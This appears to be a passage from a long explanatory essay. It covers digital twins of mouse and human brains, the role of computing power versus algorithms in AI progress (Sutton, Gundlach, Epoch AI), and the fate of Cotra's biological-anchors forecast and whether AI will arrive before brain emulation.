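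Wang's team also tested whether the twin could predict anatomy. Researchers had recorded activity in part of one mouse's visual cortex, then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. Wang's team fitted the twin to that mouse and used the features it had assigned to each neuron to predict the cell's physical properties. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that the twin predicted the types and locations of thousands of neurons and the connections between them, and that the team checked these predictions against the microscope images. According to The Debrief, the team applied the model to more than 70,000 neurons without having trained it on anatomical data.

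A model that ignores a brain region's parts can still provide evidence about them. For example, neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, so knowing what two neurons respond to improves a guess about whether they are linked. This evidence falls far short of a wiring diagram, because many circuits could produce the same responses. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed activity are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, and they want experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons.

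The twin does part of what the visual cortex does, since it turns images into the activity that the rest of the brain would receive. Researchers can run experiments on it in hours that would take years with living mice. But they can't remove one type of inhibitory neuron and see what happens, because the twin's central network has no such neurons. For that they would need something like the Allen Institute's model of the same region. Improving the twin would not necessarily bring researchers closer to a copy of the visual cortex.

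### Stanford's plan for a human twin

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a plan to build a digital twin of the human brain. The researchers intend to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. The experiments will run in ten rounds, each adding a new area of mental life. In the first round, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced.

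Nobody can record thousands of single neurons throughout a healthy person's brain, so the project relies on two scanners. A powerful MRI machine shows where activity occurs to within about a millimetre, but it measures blood oxygen, which changes slowly. Wearable magnetic sensors follow activity from one millisecond to the next but locate it less precisely. The team will use each in turn to record brain activity during the same kinds of task, then train one AI model on the results.

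Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out a "super-resolution hypothesis" that a model forced to match precise maps, precise timing and rich behaviour all at once will describe brain activity in finer detail than any of the measurements. The institute expects this detail to rival what electrodes inside the brain could provide. It also hopes to use the model to reverse-engineer the principles of neural circuits, so fitting the model is supposed to lead to understanding eventually.

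The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be. The most obvious difficulty is averaging, which was also a problem with the scanner data behind Lu's human-sized network. Even a cubic millimetre of human cortex holds about 30,000 neurons, and many different patterns of activity in them would give the same MRI reading. Magnetic recordings and behaviour rule out some of these patterns, but probably not most. Wang's team could infer anatomy from activity because they had recorded individual cells, but Stanford will have no such recordings to train on.

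A similar doubt applies to digital twins of the human brain in general. In the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, the AI researcher Ruohan Zhang argues that the number of simulated cells matters less than how much of a living person's brain anyone can observe and track over time. By this standard, Stanford's model could predict a scan very well and still be a poor guide to the neurons behind it.

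The super-resolution hypothesis can at least be tested. Stanford plans to check the model against simpler models, other laboratories' data and conditions left out of its training. A stricter test would involve people with epilepsy who already have electrodes in their brains, like the volunteers for Hampson's prosthesis. If the model could predict the firing of their individual neurons from scans alone, most of the doubts about its detail would disappear.

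## What AI built without copying the brain shows about computing power

The most capable AI systems learn in a similar way to digital twins, but mostly from text and other things people have made instead of recordings of brains. Their builders didn't copy a brain's parts or work from a theory of how the brain thinks. The success of these systems is evidence about whether building an intelligent machine requires copying or understanding a brain, and about how far computing power can replace both.

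### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), made the best-known case for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can use more computation have eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. The computing power available to a researcher hardly changes during a typical project, so adding expert knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Soon afterwards far more computing power becomes available, and the added knowledge often makes the program too complicated to take advantage of it.

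In 1997 a computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by searching through huge numbers of moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to exploit the game's special structure, and they complained that "brute force" search was not how people played. About 20 years later, programs beat Go champions by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, programs that used hidden Markov models and a lot of arithmetic beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges, which is also where Marr's theory started. Later neural networks did much better with little built in except convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image.

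Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them, chiefly search and learning. This also counts against copying an adult brain region, since its wiring consists largely of discoveries already made. Advocates of copying can answer that a scanner would capture the complexity, so nobody would have to write it by hand. But a copy makes poor use of extra computation. A faster machine would run the same copy faster, whereas AI developers can use one to train a larger network on more data.

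The lesson is easy to overstate, because these advances also depended on human knowledge. Convolution builds in knowledge about images, and Kunihiko Fukushima based an early convolutional network partly on experiments with the visual cortex of cats. People also had to invent all of Sutton's general methods. In his examples, knowledge about how to learn was more useful in the long run than knowledge about chess or speech.

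### How training replaces design

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model, for example, receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training nudges each parameter θ in the direction that reduces the average error L:

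θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

where η sets the size of the nudge. The program then repeats this with more text. The procedure is called gradient descent.

Gradient descent is a search through possible networks, but a guided one. It doesn't have to try every combination of values, because one backward pass through the network gives the slope for every parameter at once. Running a typical language model forwards takes about two operations per parameter for each word, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four more. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion words and word fragments, so training it took about

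6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

A language model's developers choose the general form of the network, the training text and the measure of error. They don't program in rules of grammar or facts about geography, and they can't say what most of the parameters do. Training produces a working system that its builders don't understand. Advocates of brute-force simulation hoped to get such a system by copying the brain.

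Brains still contributed a great deal, because people wrote the training text. A model trained only to predict that text simulates the writers in the narrow sense but does not emulate them.

### Fast computers without the right algorithm

In 2008 the supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith later judged more likely than not to be enough to match a human brain. No general AI appeared, so Russell and Lanier were right that hardware alone was not enough.

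This is a weaker test than it looks, because creating an intelligent program takes far more computation than running one. Even at full speed, Roadrunner would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3. Researchers in 2008 also lacked the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, the Transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually measure an improvement in algorithms by the computation it saves. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, they count it as a threefold gain in efficiency, and

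effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The yearly gain in efficiency is much harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

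Since the two growth rates multiply, logarithms give a fair way to split the credit. If computation grows fivefold a year and efficiency twofold, computation accounts for

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 2) ≈ 70%

of the growth in effective compute. If efficiency grows 50-fold, the share falls to 29%. The estimates therefore don't settle which of the two has contributed more.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calculates the yearly improvement in efficiency as e^(Δb/k), where k is the gain in capability from extra computation and Δb is the yearly gain that computation doesn't explain. Both were estimated from a family of related models. With k at 0.18 and Δb at 0.30, the improvement is about fivefold, but the 95% interval runs from 2 to 10. One source of the uncertainty is the estimate of k. If it is too low, some of the gain from computation would be attributed to algorithms.

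Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced that gain. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain.

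Gundlach's team then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to a typical large training run of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between network size and training data a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. In logarithmic terms, the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, accounted for 88% of the gain.

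These figures are a long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. By the same extrapolation, Roadrunner would have needed more than 3,000 years to train an LSTM to GPT-3's level. If the figures are roughly right, much of the argument over computation versus algorithms is misplaced, because the most important algorithm was valuable for making better use of large amounts of computation, the property Sutton recommended looking for.

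Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and that they should count computation, algorithms and data separately. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, shows how much data can matter. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation, though the larger model had to be trained first.

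*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the findings. It attributes advances by the leading models mainly to more training computation. Algorithms shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period studied, and developers' private methods made up to a 61-fold difference. Yet the computation needed for more modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. More computation seems to make a new ability possible, and better methods then reduce how much computation that ability needs.

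This combination has taken AI a long way without brain simulation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

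### Cotra's forecast

Brain estimates still helped AI researchers judge how large a trained network might have to be. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used them to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and she drew heavily on Carlsmith's work. She added a factor of ten because the network designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than brains. A network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if it resembled existing ones. She then estimated the computation needed to train it:

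training computation = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the computation the model uses per second of experience. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience before the model gets useful feedback. The last term is the number of pieces of feedback a model with P parameters needs, which Cotra extrapolated from smaller networks. She was most uncertain about the horizon. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a research programme might wait years for each piece of feedback. Her central estimates ran from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

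She combined these with three other ways of using biology:

| What sets the training requirement | Cotra's weight |
| --- | --- |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 12 days | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of up to 32 years | 15% |
| Network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Computation by one human brain while growing up | 5% |
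| Computation by all animal brains during evolution | 10% |
| None of these is enough | 10% |

Finally, Cotra projected the price of computation, spending on AI and the efficiency of algorithms. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The forecast has little to do with brute-force simulation, because it uses only one number from the brain and assumes that training will find the program.

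### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 1990s, thought even that number was useless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, he argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the amount of hardware. He cited Moravec as a warning. In 1988, Moravec had expected human-level AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10¹³ operations per second. The supercomputer Roadrunner was 100 times faster than that in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive by 2010.

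Yudkowsky compared the method to forecasting from electrical power. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because machines use energy so differently from brains. He held that machines also use computation too differently for the comparison to mean anything. His argument goes too far, because computation is much closer to what a mind does than power consumption is, and adding computation to a learning algorithm has repeatedly improved its results.

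Yudkowsky had a better argument about algorithms. He pointed out that Cotra's assumed rate of improvement seemed to imply that researchers could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 model, using pre-2017 methods and only about twice the computation. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that Transformers had about a 77-fold advantage over LSTMs for the training runs of 2017.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra's forecast was meant to bound the date, not pinpoint it. If an expensive method would work with enough computation, by the time people can afford it, somebody will probably have used it or found something cheaper. The forecast would then be a soft upper limit on how long AI will take, even if its builders use a method nobody has thought of yet.

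Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about whether the compute-intensive method would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a design fairly close to GPT's was a strong contender for transformative AI.

### How the forecasts have fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with later data. She was close on spending and the price of computation, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

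Alexander traces most of the error to Cotra's reliance on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this part of the forecast. If Gundlach's team is right, some of the faster progress came from the growth in computation itself, and a model that treats progress and computation as independent can't capture that.

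The predicted date can't be checked yet, but forecasts are now well before it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020 the median forecast for the first general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2062, and that by April 2026 it was 2032.

Yudkowsky correctly expected that Cotra's forecast would prove too late and that better algorithms would matter more than she assumed. He was wrong about GPT, whose successors kept improving with scale, although developers also added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. As Alexander notes, the new approach to AI that Yudkowsky expected has not appeared.

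Karnofsky's reading of Cotra's estimate as an upper limit has held up best. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it reaches about 5 × 10²⁹ operations by 2026, roughly a twentieth of Cotra's lowest central estimate for a brain-sized network. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis with less compute than that estimate, which therefore looks more like a generous upper limit than a threshold. But almost any early success is consistent with an upper limit, so Karnofsky's standard was loose, and his own median of around 2060 now looks late.

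### What each side can claim

People who said that computing power was not the missing ingredient can claim that an algorithm was needed. Roadrunner did nothing to advance general intelligence, and even a much faster machine would have gained far less from its speed with the algorithms of the day than with the one that later worked. But they were wrong to treat the shortage of computation as unimportant. The algorithm that worked needed enormous amounts of computation, and researchers with small machines could not have seen how good the algorithm was.

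Their opponents can claim that nobody needed to explain how the brain works to build AI. Allen and Greaves had expected AI to require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and it did not. Marr's top level still applies in a reduced form, because developers have to specify a task, such as predicting the next word, but they don't have to explain how to do it.

The success of language models removes one of the main reasons for copying a brain region. Moravec valued neural simulation partly because it would spare people the search for the brain's algorithms, and training turned out to be another way to avoid that search. Their success doesn't make copying a region any more feasible, since a language model contains no measurements of synapses.

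### Will AI arrive before brain emulation?

By 2026, most people who compared brain emulation with AI expected AI to come first, as Moravec had in 2000. Igarashi's projected dates for cell-level simulations of mouse and human brains are both later than the Metaculus forecast for general AI. Much more funding could speed up emulation, but Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people who work specifically on it.

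The remaining disagreement is over how much AI would then speed up emulation. It would help most with analysis. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have mapped, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours, so nobody could finish without AI. Capable AI could also design better neuron models and find their parameters with less computation, as Aster did for the zebrafish forecasts.

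It would help much less with physical work. Laboratories would still have to preserve, slice, expand, stain and photograph the tissue. Even with faster optics than today's high-resolution methods use, imaging a human brain in one year might take 16,000 microscopes. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can measure how they learn. Researchers would also want a working copy of a mouse first, because scanning destroys the brain and they couldn't go back for a molecule they forgot to label.

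On an optimistic schedule, emulation would take about six months once AI can do all the intellectual work, though more than a year seems likelier. These are guesses, since nobody knows how many measurements the update rules require. Even several years would be far faster than the pace of neuroscience so far. The physical steps are a good reason to doubt that emulation would follow immediately, but not to doubt that AI would bring it much closer.

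Cheap AI would also weaken the economic case for emulation. The 1 to 3 petabytes estimated by Zanichelli and colleagues would fill the fast memory of 12,500 to 37,500 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, running one simulated brain would cost $25,000 to $75,000 an hour, and the simulation might still be slower than a person. Few employers would pay that for work a trained network could do. The customers would be people who specifically need a simulated brain, such as a doctor testing a treatment for epilepsy or someone who hopes to survive as a copy.
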